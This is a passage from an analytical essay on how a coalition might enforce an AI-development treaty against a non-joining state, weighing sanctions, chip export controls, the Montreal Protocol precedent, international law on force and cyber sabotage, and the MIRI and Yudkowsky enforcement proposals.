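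The same trade ban can serve different purposes. In *Why Economic Sanctions Do Not Work*, Pape (1997) uses "sanctions" only for measures that damage a country's economy to make its government change a political decision. He defines economic warfare as measures that weaken a rival's ability to arm, which a strategic embargo does by withholding a few critical goods. In Schelling's terms, sanctions are coercion, while a strategic embargo is closer to brute force because it can work without the target's consent.

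### Why success rates range from 4 to 56 per cent

The best-known count of successful sanctions is in *Economic Sanctions Reconsidered* (3rd ed., 2007), by Gary Hufbauer, Jeffrey Schott, Kimberly Ann Elliott and Barbara Oegg. They scored both the outcome of each episode and the contribution of sanctions from 1 to 4, multiplied the two scores, and counted 9 or more as a success. Sanctions could therefore count as successful even if they won only part of what the sender wanted and other kinds of pressure helped. Hufbauer's *Sanctions Sometimes Succeed* brings the total to 224 episodes since 1914 and reports success in a third of them.

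Pape re-examined the 115 episodes in an earlier edition, which had reported 40 successes, and accepted only five of those successes. He argued that force had settled 18 of the other 35. He found no evidence that the target had made the concession in eight, classified six as something other than sanctions, and judged three indeterminate. His recount lowers the success rate from 35 per cent to 4 per cent.

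Pape asked whether sanctions work on their own, while Hufbauer and his co-authors asked whether they help. Hufbauer writes that sanctions seldom achieve major objectives without the use or threat of force, so the two sides disagree less about ambitious demands than their counts of successful sanctions suggest. David Baldwin, another political scientist, concluded that people in this debate "are talking about different things." He would count sanctions as at least partly successful whenever they harm a target that refuses to comply, but Pape objects that by this standard sanctions could never fail.

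Morgan, Bapat and Kobayashi (2014), in *Threat and Imposition of Economic Sanctions 1945-2005*, list 1,412 cases of threatened or imposed sanctions, 567 of which never went beyond a threat. The success rate is 27 per cent if success means that the target at least partly gave in. It is 56 per cent if negotiated settlements also count and cases with no known outcome are excluded. Almost half of those successes came at the threat stage. Nearly half of all the cases were trade disputes, in which governments often bargain over a tariff that neither side considers vital.

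In *The Global Sanctions Data Base*, Felbermayr, Kirilakha and colleagues (2020) judge whether sanctions succeeded from official statements or from press reports that indirectly confirm those statements. Their database does not include threatened sanctions. By this measure, sanctions at least partly achieved about half of their stated goals, according to The New York Times (2022). This figure is probably too high, because governments have little reason to announce that their own sanctions failed.

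| Source | Cases | What counts as success | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hufbauer | 224 episodes | Goals partly met, with a substantial contribution from sanctions | 34% |
| Pape | 115 episodes | Target conceded because of sanctions, without force | 4% |
| Morgan and colleagues | 1,412 threats and sanctions | Target gave in at least partly | 27% |
| Morgan and colleagues | 1,024 with a known outcome | Target gave in or negotiated a settlement | 56% |

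None of these averages is specific to large rivals facing large demands. In Hufbauer's figures, sanctions succeeded in half of the 46 episodes with modest aims, such as freeing a political prisoner. They succeeded in four of the 20 attempts to stop a military adventure, and in none of the ten attempts since 1970. The success rate was 46 per cent between countries on cordial terms and 18 per cent between antagonists, and most of the partial successes between antagonists also involved military force or the threat of it. Bapat, Heinrich and colleagues warn that findings about which conditions help sanctions succeed often depend on which cases and statistical model researchers choose, but this pattern is what one would expect.

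Hufbauer adds that neither the Soviet Union, nor China, nor modern Russia has yielded to Western sanctions, which is slightly too strong because the Soviet Union made a very minor concession to Britain in 1933. Britain banned most Soviet imports that April after a Moscow court jailed two British engineers, and Stalin's government released them on 1 July.

The United States might also be the state that refuses. Morgan and colleagues found that it was both the most frequent user and the most frequent target of sanctions, and Hufbauer reports that sanctions succeeded 47 per cent of the time against democracies and 27 per cent against autocracies. But few of the targets in either list were nearly as large, and a large economy can absorb a lot of lost trade. A study described in the Leibniz Association's *Effective sanctions* used data going back to 1920 and found that blocking trade worth 1 per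 cent of a country's GDP lowered its GDP by only 0.3 percentage points on average over five years.

### The League of Nations and Italy

Italy invaded Abyssinia, today's Ethiopia, in October 1935, and about fifty members of the League of Nations agreed to impose sanctions. From 18 November they refused to lend to Italy, buy its goods, or sell it arms and materials such as rubber, tin and nickel. But they kept selling it oil, and Britain left the Suez Canal open to Italian troopships. Italian forces took the Abyssinian capital in May 1936, and the League lifted its sanctions that July.

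A League committee estimated in February 1936 that an oil embargo could take effect within about three and a half months if every supplier joined. The United States was not a member, and American companies had increased their sales to Italy. Hitler's interpreter later recalled Mussolini saying that an oil embargo would have forced him out of Abyssinia within a week, though Mussolini may have been exaggerating. In 1935 he had let Britain and France believe that he would treat an oil embargo as an act of war. They withheld the measure most likely to work, partly because they feared it would lead to the war that sanctions were supposed to avoid, and partly because they wanted his help against Germany.

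In *The Economic Weapon* (2022), the historian Nicholas Mulder argues that the fear of sanctions made the 1930s more dangerous. The Allied blockade in the First World War had helped cause mass hunger in Germany, and now dozens of countries had shown they could agree to cut off a great power. Italy launched a drive for self-sufficiency in March 1936. Later that year, Hitler's Four Year Plan invested heavily in synthetic fuel and rubber so that Germany could survive a blockade. Leaders whose countries could not make what they needed had a reason to conquer land that had it.

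Mulder's argument explains the timing and urgency of these programmes better than the ambitions behind them. Hitler had wanted territory in eastern Europe since the 1920s, and Germany was already restricting imports in 1934 because it was short of foreign currency. The threat of sanctions had worked on smaller states. Mulder cites Yugoslavia in 1921 and Greece in 1925, which both pulled back from border conflicts. Neither could hope to become self-sufficient or seize what it lacked.

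### Russia since 2022

After Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, Western governments froze about $300 billion of its central bank's reserves, cut many of its banks off from the SWIFT payment network, and banned exports of chips and other goods that its army could use. The European Union later stopped most imports of Russian oil. The G7 countries also barred their shipping and insurance companies from handling Russian crude sold above a set price, initially $60 a barrel. Yalcin and colleagues call these the most comprehensive sanctions ever imposed on a major economy.

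In April 2022 the International Monetary Fund expected the Russian economy to shrink by 8.5 per cent that year. It shrank by little more than 1 per cent, grew by about 4 per cent in each of the next two years, and slowed to about 1 per cent in 2025. Much of the growth came from military spending, which raises GDP without making most Russians better off. High inflation led the central bank to raise its interest rate to 21 per cent by late 2024. The sanctions and the war both hurt the economy, but the government could still pay for the fighting.

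Yalcin and colleagues estimate that the 2022 and 2023 sanctions reduced Russia's trade with the countries imposing them by about 24 per cent, relative to its trade with countries that did not. American and Canadian sanctions had the largest effects, and British and Japanese ones the smallest. Russia's trade with China, India and Turkey became easier, by more than the usual shift of trade towards other partners could explain. Yalcin and colleagues suggest that this might even have left Russia better off overall, but that seems doubtful because their estimates measure changes in trade, not living standards, and they warn that wartime trade data are unreliable.

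Russia's arms industry expanded, and in early 2024 NATO officials estimated that it was making about three million artillery shells a year, more than twice as many as the United States and Europe together. Ukrainian investigators kept finding Western chips in newly built Russian missiles. The chips had arrived through traders in China, Hong Kong, Turkey and elsewhere. Russia also assembled a fleet of old tankers with obscure owners to carry its oil outside the price cap. In *Hit It with Your Best Shot*, Kilcrease (2026) examined 20 American campaigns of economic pressure and concluded that such adaptation is inevitable, and that whether rivals keep trading with the target matters as much as whether allies stop.

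The American government warned of sanctions before the invasion, but the threat did not deter Russia, and the sanctions that followed did not end the invasion. At the end of 2025 Russia was still fighting and still demanding Ukrainian land that its army had not captured. Felbermayr, Morgan and colleagues (2024), in *Economic Sanctions*, recall that in 2022 scholars agreed almost unanimously that sanctions would do serious economic damage but would not make Russia leave Ukraine. Most still favoured severe sanctions, which makes sense if the aim is to leave an enemy with less money for weapons. Without sanctions Russia might have produced more and better weapons, though nobody can say how many more.

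Europe also suffered because it depended on gas from Russia, the country it was sanctioning. After Russia cut deliveries in 2022, European gas prices peaked that August at more than ten times their normal level. European governments spent hundreds of billions of euros shielding households and companies from the increase.

### American chip controls on China

The export controls that the United States introduced in October 2022 are the closest parallel to denying compute to a country outside an AI treaty. They barred sales to China of the most powerful AI chips and of advanced machines for making them. The limits covered both a chip's processing power and how fast it exchanged data with other chips, which matters in training large models. Japan and the Netherlands, which make much of the essential machinery, added their own controls in 2023.

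*How to Fight an Economic War* (Fishman, 2026) describes US export controls on China as a strategy of attrition, meant to contain China's technology without changing its government's behaviour. Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, said the aim was to keep "as large of a lead as possible". Washington never offered to lift the controls if China stopped training large models. The controls are therefore evidence of how far other countries can slow a rival's AI work, but not of whether China would agree to stop it.

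Fishman says an economic chokepoint requires a near monopoly, no quick substitute, and the ability to hurt the target much more than oneself. AI chips nearly meet these conditions. The American company Nvidia has more than 85 per cent of the market, and its best chips come from factories in Taiwan that need Dutch machines. But American controls on chip exports to China had gaps from the start. Nvidia designed slower chips that stayed just inside the limits, and when Washington tightened the rules in 2023, it designed the H20 to fit the new ones. Analysts think it sold China about a million H20s in 2024.

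Smugglers brought in better chips. In 2025 researchers at the Center for a New American Security, the think tank where Kilcrease works, estimated that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips were smuggled into China in 2024, with a central estimate of 140,000. The wide range reflects how little is known about the smuggling. Chinese companies could also rent computing power from data centres abroad without importing chips.

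Domestic production has been slower. An American official told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, could make no more than 200,000 of them that year. In December, Reuters reported that Chinese engineers had built their own prototype of the Dutch machine needed to make the most advanced chips. The prototype had not yet produced a working chip, and people involved thought 2030 was a realistic date for one. If they are right, China will have taken about a decade to replace equipment that the United States first persuaded the Dutch to withhold in 2019.

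The controls probably slowed Chinese laboratories. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, said in 2024 that his company's problem was the ban on advanced chips, not a lack of money. But DeepSeek then used about 2,000 of Nvidia's slower chips for the main training run of a model that rivalled leading American ones, and other Chinese companies have released strong models since. Scarcity gave them a reason to use each chip more efficiently. The length of the delay is a guess, because nobody can observe what these companies would have built with unlimited chips.

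### Rare earths and the H200

China has a chokepoint of its own because it refines about 90 per cent of the world's rare earths, a group of metals used in motors, missiles and electronics. In April 2025, President Trump announced steep new tariffs and China began to require export licences for seven of these metals. The escalation that followed left most Chinese goods facing American tariffs of 170 per cent within days (Gao 2025, *From Great “Liberator” to “Landlord Seeking Rent”*). The two governments agreed to a truce on 12 May. That month Ford closed a Chicago car factory for a week because it could not get enough rare-earth magnets.

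Gao thinks China negotiated because it needed the American market, but Fishman points out that China set a record for total exports that year by selling more elsewhere. The United States could not similarly turn elsewhere for rare earths. Fishman estimates that China would give up at most a couple of billion dollars in exports to do more than $600 billion of damage to the American economy. The damage figure comes from a model of a 30 per cent cut in the supply of neodymium, which was not among the seven metals, and it looks high for such a small market. Even if the damage were a tenth of that, it would still far exceed China's losses.

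The pressure also affected US chip controls. Washington stopped sales of the H20 chip to China in April 2025 but agreed in July to allow them again, and the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, said this was part of the deal to get magnets. In October China extended its controls to five more metals and to some foreign products that contained traces of Chinese rare earths. Trump threatened an additional 100 per cent tariff. After he met Xi Jinping on 30 October, China suspended the new rules for a year, and the United States suspended a rule that would have extended its export blacklists to the subsidiaries of listed companies.

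That December Trump said he would let Nvidia sell China the H200, a chip with more than six times the processing power of the H20, in return for a quarter of the revenue. Rules issued in January 2026 capped sales at half the volume sold to American customers. But the Chinese government had been telling companies to avoid Nvidia's chips and buy Chinese ones, and it held up the imports. In February Nvidia said it had earned nothing from the H200 in China so far and did not know whether China would allow the imports.

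China retaliated until the United States relaxed its controls, and then hesitated to buy the chips this made available. Its leaders seem to have decided that relying on American chips was more dangerous than having fewer chips for a while. In 2024, they had already set up a state fund of about $47 billion to invest in the chip industry. The controls may have delayed China's AI work, but they strengthened its resolve to build a chip supply that no foreign government could cut off.

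Fishman identifies a choice that any coalition would also face. A government can sell the target as much as possible so that a later threat to cut off supplies is a stronger deterrent, or it can cut off supplies at once to weaken the target. American policy has wavered between the two. Lutnick wanted China "addicted" to American chips, while Secretary of State Marco Rubio pushed for tighter limits. A coalition that hoped to make China join an agreement would want China to depend on foreign chips, but every earlier embargo has given Beijing a reason to avoid that dependence.

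### The Montreal Protocol

The 1987 Montreal Protocol is the most successful use of trade penalties to enforce a collective-action agreement. In it, 24 countries and the European Community agreed to limit chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), ozone-destroying gases used in refrigerators and aerosol cans. From 1990 the parties banned imports of CFCs from non-parties, and they later banned exports to them and imports of some products containing the gases. A country that had not joined was exempt if it showed that it met the limits. Every member of the United Nations has since joined, and countries have phased out almost all production of CFCs.

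The Montreal Protocol's trade ban made staying out less attractive as membership grew. If countries with a tenth of the world market join, an outsider loses a tenth of its customers and suppliers, but if nine-tenths join, it is almost isolated. The ban also stopped CFC factories from moving to countries outside the treaty. Parties lost little by applying it, because their companies no longer had to compete with cheap imports from outsiders. The ban worked mainly as a threat, like the tariff in Nordhaus's climate club, and Barrett credits it with much of the treaty's success.

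Other conditions made the threat easier to accept. Fewer than two dozen companies made most of the world's CFCs, and the largest, DuPont of the United States, expected to sell the substitutes. American officials calculated that cutting CFCs would prevent enough skin cancers to be worthwhile for the United States even if no other country did the same, so the largest producing country had no incentive to free ride.

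China and India at first refused to join the Montreal Protocol because it would have made refrigerators more expensive. In 1990 the parties created a fund to pay poorer countries' extra costs, starting with $160 million over three years and promising $80 million more if China and India joined. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992. Both had faced the treaty's trade ban before the fund existed, so the ban alone had not persuaded them.

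Russia admitted in 1995 that it could not meet the Montreal Protocol's deadline for ending CFC production. The other parties limited its CFC exports while foreign donors helped pay to close its factories, and it stopped making CFCs in 2000. A nuclear-armed country therefore complied under light economic pressure, but it was compensated and had no serious interest in continuing production. China complied less completely. In 2018 scientists reported that someone was again releasing large amounts of a banned CFC, and researchers used air measurements from South Korea and Japan to trace much of it to eastern China. The Chinese government closed illegal plants, and the emissions fell.

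Advanced chips also come from very few manufacturers, so a similar ban on trade with non-parties would be feasible. But a refrigerator works about as well with another gas, whereas a country that gives up frontier AI has no equivalent substitute. The fund could cover a factory owner's costs with a few million dollars. Nobody knows what payment would compensate a government for giving up a lead in AI that it expects to bring wealth and military power. A rival that could afford the payment might also not be trusted to keep making it.

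### Economic pressure compared with force

Sanctions cost the sender less than a war with a major power, but governments often underestimate the cost. Nvidia wrote off $4.5 billion in one quarter when Washington stopped sales of its H20 chip. Kilcrease calls it a myth that economic pressure costs the United States nothing, since officials also have to track shipments, investigate companies and persuade allies to do the same. But these costs are spread across many firms and taxpayers, and a government can end them when it likes by lifting the sanctions, whereas it can't choose when retaliation for an attack will stop.

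Air strikes can stop work at a site in a day, but successful sanctions in Hufbauer's list took 4.4 years on average. That may be far too slow if laboratories release much better models every few months. An embargo on chips begins to work sooner because it stops new purchases immediately, but a country can keep using the chips it already owns. The embargo therefore slows a country that needs many more chips for its next model, but hardly affects one that has enough to finish the model it is training.

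Sanctions are also easier to undo than bombing, which should make it easier to assure a target that compliance will end the pressure. Washington, for example, reversed its ban on the H20 after three months. But Yalcin and colleagues found that governments seldom lift sanctions, so the assurance is often weak. Lifting sanctions also cannot undo the ways countries have adapted to them. After the United States restricted Russian access to its financial system in 2014, China started its own payment network, which Fishman says now has about 1,700 participating institutions. China will keep that network even if the sanctions on Russia are lifted.

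Sanctions carry a lower risk of war than air strikes, but the 1941 oil embargo on Japan shows that the risk can still be high when a country loses access to something it needs and could seize by force. China responded to more than three years of chip controls with trade measures and subsidies, but those controls were partial, and Chinese companies could still buy, rent or smuggle a good deal of computing power. A complete embargo that left China falling further behind each year would come closer to the sudden shift in power that makes preventive war attractive in Fearon's model. Most of the world's advanced AI chips are made in Taiwan, which China claims as its territory, so Beijing could respond by cutting off everyone else's supply.

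## Law and ethics of force against a state that will not cooperate

Governments are generally free to stop selling chips to another country, but they need a legal justification to blockade or bomb it. Article 2(4) of the United Nations Charter bans "the threat or use of force" against any state's territory or political independence. The delegates who drafted it in 1945 rejected a Brazilian proposal to ban economic coercion as well, so most lawyers take "force" to mean military force.

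The UN Charter bans threats of force as well as attacks. In 1996 the International Court of Justice advised that threatening force is unlawful whenever using it would be. A coalition with no legal right to bomb a country would therefore break the law by threatening air strikes unless the country stopped training AI models, even if the country gave in at once.

The UN Charter makes two exceptions to its ban on force. Article 51 lets a state defend itself, or an ally that asks for help, "if an armed attack occurs". Chapter VII lets the Security Council identify a threat to the peace, order sanctions and, if those are inadequate, authorise force. Some governments claim a further exception for stopping atrocities. NATO bombed Yugoslavia over Kosovo in 1999 without the Council's approval, and an independent commission later called the campaign "illegal but legitimate". According to *Atmospheric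 Intervention* (Martin 2020), the more accepted view is that no such exception exists yet.

### Outsiders and the veto

Under the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a treaty creates no obligations for a state that has not joined it, unless that state consents. The convention also makes a treaty void if a state concluded it because of an unlawful threat or use of force. A government that signed an AI treaty to avoid being bombed could later argue that it had never been bound. The parties could not make force against outsiders lawful by writing a right of self-defence against them into the treaty, because Article 103 of the UN Charter gives Charter obligations priority over those in any other agreement.

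A state that has not joined a treaty still has some duties under customary law. In July 2025 the International Court of Justice advised that customary law requires all states to try to prevent significant harm to the climate. Lawyers could argue for a similar duty concerning dangerous AI, but Martin stresses that a breach of such a duty does not entitle other states to use force.

The Security Council can impose obligations on states that never agreed to them. In 2004, it ordered every country to pass laws to keep weapons of mass destruction away from terrorists. McIntosh (2024) argues that the Council should declare climate change a threat to the peace and use the same power to make states act.

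A Security Council decision to impose sanctions or authorize force needs nine of 15 votes and no veto from China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom or the United States. A state involved in a dispute must abstain when the Council votes on a peaceful settlement, but not when it votes on sanctions or force. Washington and Beijing could therefore each block such measures against themselves or their allies. The Baruch Plan tried to remove the veto for atomic violations because a permanent member could shield itself in this way. In December 2021 Russia even vetoed a resolution that would only have made climate risks a regular part of the Council's conflict-prevention work.

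The UN Security Council could authorise force in Korea in 1950 only because the Soviet Union was boycotting its meetings. When the Soviet delegate returned and blocked further action, the General Assembly, where no member has a veto, claimed the power to recommend force. In February 1951 it found that Communist China, which did not yet hold China's seat, had committed aggression in Korea. Chinese troops were already fighting United Nations forces there, so the Assembly was responding to an actual attack. Lawyers still dispute whether it could authorise force in other circumstances.

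### How soon an attack must be coming

In 1837 British forces crossed the Niagara River and burned the *Caroline*, an American steamer that was supplying rebels in Canada. Daniel Webster, the American secretary of state, replied that force in self-defence was justified only when the need for it was "instant, overwhelming, leaving no choice of means, and no moment for deliberation". Many lawyers accept pre-emptive force on roughly these terms, but few accept preventive force against a more distant danger.

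The Bush administration tried to relax the imminence test before it invaded Iraq in 2003. It argued that weapons of mass destruction could do so much harm that a state need not wait until an attack was close. Martin objects that this confuses imminence with risk, because a remote chance of an enormous loss can be a serious risk even when the loss is not about to happen.

Martin does accept a narrower argument. A state may have to act before an attack is imminent if strong evidence shows that a particular attack is very probable and the last chance to prevent it is about to pass. Supporters of a strike on an AI programme could argue that their last chance passes when the developers finish a model, because the developers can then copy it. They would still have to show that the other government planned to attack, because a laboratory that accidentally loses control of its system has not launched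 an armed attack, however many people die.

Every state could use a looser rule, which is a reason to draw the line here even though the victims would die in either case. If Washington could bomb Chinese laboratories because it feared what they might build, Beijing could bomb American ones for the same reason, and each government would decide for itself whether its fears justified an attack. The 2025 strikes on Iran raised this difficulty, since the attackers and the international inspectors disagreed about how imminent the danger was.

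### Cyber sabotage

A government might try to slow a rival's AI work through sabotage rather than bombing. Gary Corn and Eric Talbot Jensen, in the Lieber Institute's *Lieber Studies Big Data Volume*, consider whether the United States could lawfully corrupt the data that China uses to train AI. They conclude that this would probably not amount to a use of force. If it did, they think the United States could not justify it as self-defence, because China's AI development is extremely unlikely to count as an imminent armed attack.

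The usual test for whether a cyber operation is a use of force comes from the *Tallinn Manual*, a guide by legal experts convened by a NATO-affiliated centre. It compares the operation's scale and effects with those of an ordinary attack. Spoiling a training run would probably not qualify, but wrecking the machines might. Many lawyers think Stuxnet, which destroyed Iranian centrifuges, was a use of force, but according to Corn and Jensen no state has formally said so.

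Sabotage below that threshold can still be illegal, because international law forbids states to coerce one another over matters that each is free to decide for itself. Corn and Jensen think much depends on the saboteur's intent. Sabotage meant only to keep a lead is easier to defend than sabotage meant to dictate Chinese policy. A coalition enforcing an AI agreement would have the harder case to make, because it wants to change the other government's policy.

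A long campaign would be riskier still. The *Tallinn Manual* allows several small operations to count together as an armed attack, and most of its experts thought they could count even if no harm was intended. If the damage became serious enough, the country that refused to join the agreement would gain a legal right to defend itself against the countries enforcing it.

### The argument for coercion over climate change

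An illegal act can still be morally justified, and many people would consider humanity's survival a good enough reason to break the UN Charter. Philosophers and lawyers have examined this argument most thoroughly in the case of climate change, where some states also refuse to do their share.

Gilley and Kinsella (2015) argue in *Coercing Climate Action* that climate negotiations had been deadlocked since 1992, and that even the 2014 deal between the United States and China hardly changed what either country was already doing. They add that states commonly coerce one another to enforce law and international norms, so they may begin to do the same over climate change if they cannot cooperate on it. This coercion need not be military. The essay examines what would make such coercion more or less likely, not whether it would be right.

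Betz (2019) argues in *Preventive Environmental Wars* that climate change gives just cause for preventive war, even without an armed attack. His first premise is that an armed attack threatening as much harm as climate change does would plainly give just cause for war. His second is that the evidence is good enough to act on, since most climate scientists agree that the harm is coming.

Most victims of climate change have not been born, which complicates the case for a just cause. Climate policy affects where people live and whom they meet, so after a few generations it also affects which people exist. Someone born in 2150 could hardly complain that a different policy would have made her better off, because under that policy she would never have been born. Philosophers call this the Non-Identity Problem. Betz argues that there is still a just cause even if it cannot rest on the rights of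 future people. The problem mostly disappears for AI, because a disaster in the next few decades would kill people who are already alive. But the premise about evidence is much weaker for AI, since experts disagree widely about how likely a disaster is.

Other writers compare climate change with atrocities. Under the doctrine of the responsibility to protect, a government that massacres its own people loses some of its protection against outside interference. These writers reason that endangering everybody should have the same effect. Blankenship (2021), in *If You Can Bomb It, You Can Litigate It*, argues that limited force over climate change could be justified in the same way as force against genocide or torture, although the article recommends an international court rather than war. The comparison is imperfect because a government that commits genocide means to kill, while one that burns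 coal adds to a danger that its accusers also add to.

Martin imagines twenty astronauts six months from Earth and short of water. They agree to drink one cup a day each, and many cheat a little. Then they discover that a senior officer has been washing with the water every day and won't stop. Most people would probably think the crew could justifiably restrain him, even though some of them had cheated too. A nuclear-armed state is more like an officer who can blow up the ship if anyone touches him. He is just as much in the wrong, but the crew would have a strong reason to leave him alone.

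### Why a just cause is not enough

The just-war tradition requires more than a just cause for going to war. Force must also be a last resort, have a reasonable prospect of success and be proportionate, doing no more harm than the good it achieves warrants. A legitimate authority must order it, with the right intention. Betz concludes that war over climate change is probably unjustified at present, because it would be counterproductive and harm many people who bear no responsibility. He would try persuasion first, then economic pressure and limited force, and only then consider war as a possible "necessary evil". *Climate Change Mitigation and the U.N. Security Council* (2019) goes further and rejects military coercion by the Council as morally flawed and self-defeating.

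Proportionality includes harm to everyone, including people in the country under attack, whereas the earlier calculations of a strike's value included only the attacker's gains and losses. Suppose that ending all the world's emissions would avert 10,000 units of harm, and that force, if it worked, would end all of one country's emissions. All the figures in this example are invented.

| Target | Share of emissions | Harm averted if force works | Chance that it works | Expected benefit | Harm done by force |
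|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small emitter | 0.15% | 15 | 0.8 | 12 | 50 |
| Medium emitter | 3% | 300 | 0.5 | 150 | 50 |
| Large nuclear-armed emitter | 30% | 3,000 | 0.1 | 300 | 3,000 |

Force against the small emitter would probably succeed, but its emissions are too small to justify a war. The large emitter's emissions matter far more, but an attack would probably fail and might lead to a nuclear war. Only an attack on the medium emitter would be expected to do more good than harm, and only by a thin margin. This case resembles Martin's example, in which an American-led coalition attacks power stations in Brazil in 2030. If anger at the attack led other countries to abandon cuts worth 1 per cent of world emissions, the extra harm of 100 would cancel the gain. The attack would also have to be a last resort, which it would not be today, since governments have barely begun to use sanctions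 over emissions.

For AI, the size of the country matters less, because one laboratory might cause the whole disaster. Suppose any state that refuses to stop has a 10 per cent chance of causing harm of 10,000, and an attack has an 80 per cent chance of preventing it in a small state but only 10 per cent in a large one. The expected benefit of force is then 800 against the small state and 100 against the large one. Force against the small state looks proportionate, but such a state probably buys its chips abroad, so refusing to sell them would have to come first. Force against the large state is still disproportionate. It would be disproportionate even if disaster were certain, because the expected benefit would rise to only 1,000. Even then, the attack would need a better than 30 per cent chance of working. People who are convinced that AI will kill everyone therefore still have to show that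 an attack would be likely enough to stop it.

The last-resort test is harder to apply to AI than to climate change because sanctions take years and a dangerous system might arrive sooner. This brings back the argument for preventive war, that waiting only means fighting later at worse odds. But the test also requires the attackers to have first offered terms that might have made force unnecessary, including limits on their own AI work.

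The choice of target raises another problem. Martin points out that power stations are normally civilian property, and deliberately attacking civilian property is a war crime. Data centres are harder to classify because the same building may train systems for an army, which could make it a lawful military target during a war, and run a shopping website, which would not.

### A rule that reaches only weak states

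Martin sets out the case for force and then rejects it, partly because he thinks governments would use it against Brazil but not against Canada or Australia, which have some of the world's highest emissions per person. All five states with a UN Security Council veto are among those most responsible for climate change. Betz adds that no country has yet cut its own emissions enough to have the standing to coerce others, although he does not think such a country would have to be perfect.

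The unfairness of partial enforcement does not show that it is always wrong. Britain stopped Brazilian slave ships and mostly left American ones alone, but this inconsistency did not harm the people who were spared being shipped to Brazil. Police who can't arrest a powerful gangster should still stop an ordinary burglar. The 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty is openly unequal. It recognises five nuclear-armed states and forbids other members to build nuclear weapons, but it has probably helped to keep the number of nuclear powers small.

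In each of these cases, stopping one offender prevents some harm whatever the others do. With AI, this depends on how many countries could build a catastrophic system. If many could, stopping the weaker ones would remove some of the danger. If only the United States and China are close to building one, restraining everyone else would prevent very little, and the two countries that most need to be restrained would also be the ones best able to enforce the rule.

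## Proposed AI treaties and the state that stays out

The United States and China are discussing the dangers of AI, but so far they have not agreed to limit what either may build. After Xi Jinping visited the White House in September 2026, the American government announced a new dialogue on the risks and benefits of "super intelligence", President Trump's preferred name for AI, and a channel for the two countries to warn each other of serious incidents. Berkowitz (2026) pointed out in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it was unclear which incidents would qualify. The two sides also expected to compare ways of testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

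Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Scott Bessent, the American treasury secretary, said they had agreed that no major military operation should begin without human involvement. VOA reports that no written statement from the talks mentions such an agreement. Neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*. The next day Trump announced that he and Xi would set up "joint guardrails" on AI but gave no details, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026). They expect to meet again in December at the G20 summit in Miami.

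Neither the United States nor China shows any sign of wanting to slow AI development. Trump says the United States opposes "anything to control or stifle" superintelligence. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, his Commerce Department tightened its limits on China's access to AI chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent abroad, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. Xi told Trump that their countries should keep AI under human control, according to the Chinese state news agency's account quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). But China is also trying to build its own advanced chips. Anyone proposing a treaty to halt AI development therefore has to plan for at least one superpower refusing to join.

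### Yudkowsky's call for air strikes

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), made the best-known proposal for enforcing an AI treaty by force in a March 2023 essay in Time. An open letter had just called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models, which he thought was far too little. He wanted governments to shut down all large training runs, cap the computing power used for training, and lower the cap over the years, with no exceptions for governments or armies. If a country outside the agreement was building a large cluster of AI chips, the members should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike." He added that nuclear-armed allies should accept some risk of a nuclear exchange to prevent large training runs.

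Some readers thought Yudkowsky was calling for nuclear attacks on countries that refused to sign. He replied within days that he had meant conventional strikes on data centres, and that he still supported the taboo against using nuclear weapons first. But he did think the allies should strike even if the other country threatened nuclear retaliation. He wanted them to announce this well in advance, because a country that wrongly expected them to back down might defy them and start a war. In his example, the United States, Britain and China confront Russia, so both AI superpowers are already on the same side.

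Yudkowsky accepted that most treaties bind only their signatories and that an alliance threatening to strike outsiders would be extraordinary. He cited Israel's attack on Osirak as a precedent, but no treaty authorised that raid, and Iraq had no nuclear weapons to respond with.

A clear warning can correct a target's mistake about what the allies intend, but the allies would still have to be willing to carry it out. In the earlier example of a strike that leads to nuclear war, the strike has a 30 per cent chance of working and the attacker loses 2,000, while extinction counts as a loss of 10,000. The strike would be worthwhile only if the attacker put the chance of extinction above about 67 per cent. Yudkowsky easily meets that threshold because he considers extinction the obvious result of building superintelligence with anything like present methods, but few governments are likely to meet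 it.

### The MIRI draft

In November 2025, MIRI researchers published a full draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025). It proposes a coalition led by the United States and China that would halt progress towards superintelligence, perhaps for decades. The website for Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* has a similar draft, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, which warns that its authors are not policymakers or well versed in international law.

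The MIRI draft bans new training runs that use more than 10²⁴ operations, the basic calculations a chip performs. Runs above 10²² need approval, and governments must move any cluster of chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s into a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. At the speed the drafters assume, they would take about a week to perform 10²² operations and two years to perform 10²⁴, so anyone cheating with a small hidden cluster would make slow progress.

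Between 50 and 100 models exceeded the upper limit by mid-2025. Scher and colleagues set the limit low because nobody can reliably predict what a model will be able to do before training it, and because better algorithms keep reducing the computation needed to reach a given level of ability. They cite an estimate that this amount falls by two-thirds every year. The draft therefore also restricts research that would make general-purpose AI more capable.

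Members would normally refuse to sell AI chips, or the machines for making them, to countries outside the agreement. An outsider could still rent monitored chips in member countries, though the drafters suggest that the coalition could stop this too. As a reason to join, they point out that members could make and own chips without provoking a response. This is partly a reward and partly a threat, because the treaty also describes what the response could be.

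### Article XII

Article XII of the MIRI draft lets any member take "Protective Actions" if credible evidence shows that a state, whether a member or not, is trying to develop superintelligence in breach of the limits, or is about to. Except in an emergency, the member must first try measures such as trade restrictions, asset freezes, visa bans or an appeal to the UN Security Council. If those fail, it may sabotage the work through cyber operations, seize chips or destroy AI hardware by military force.

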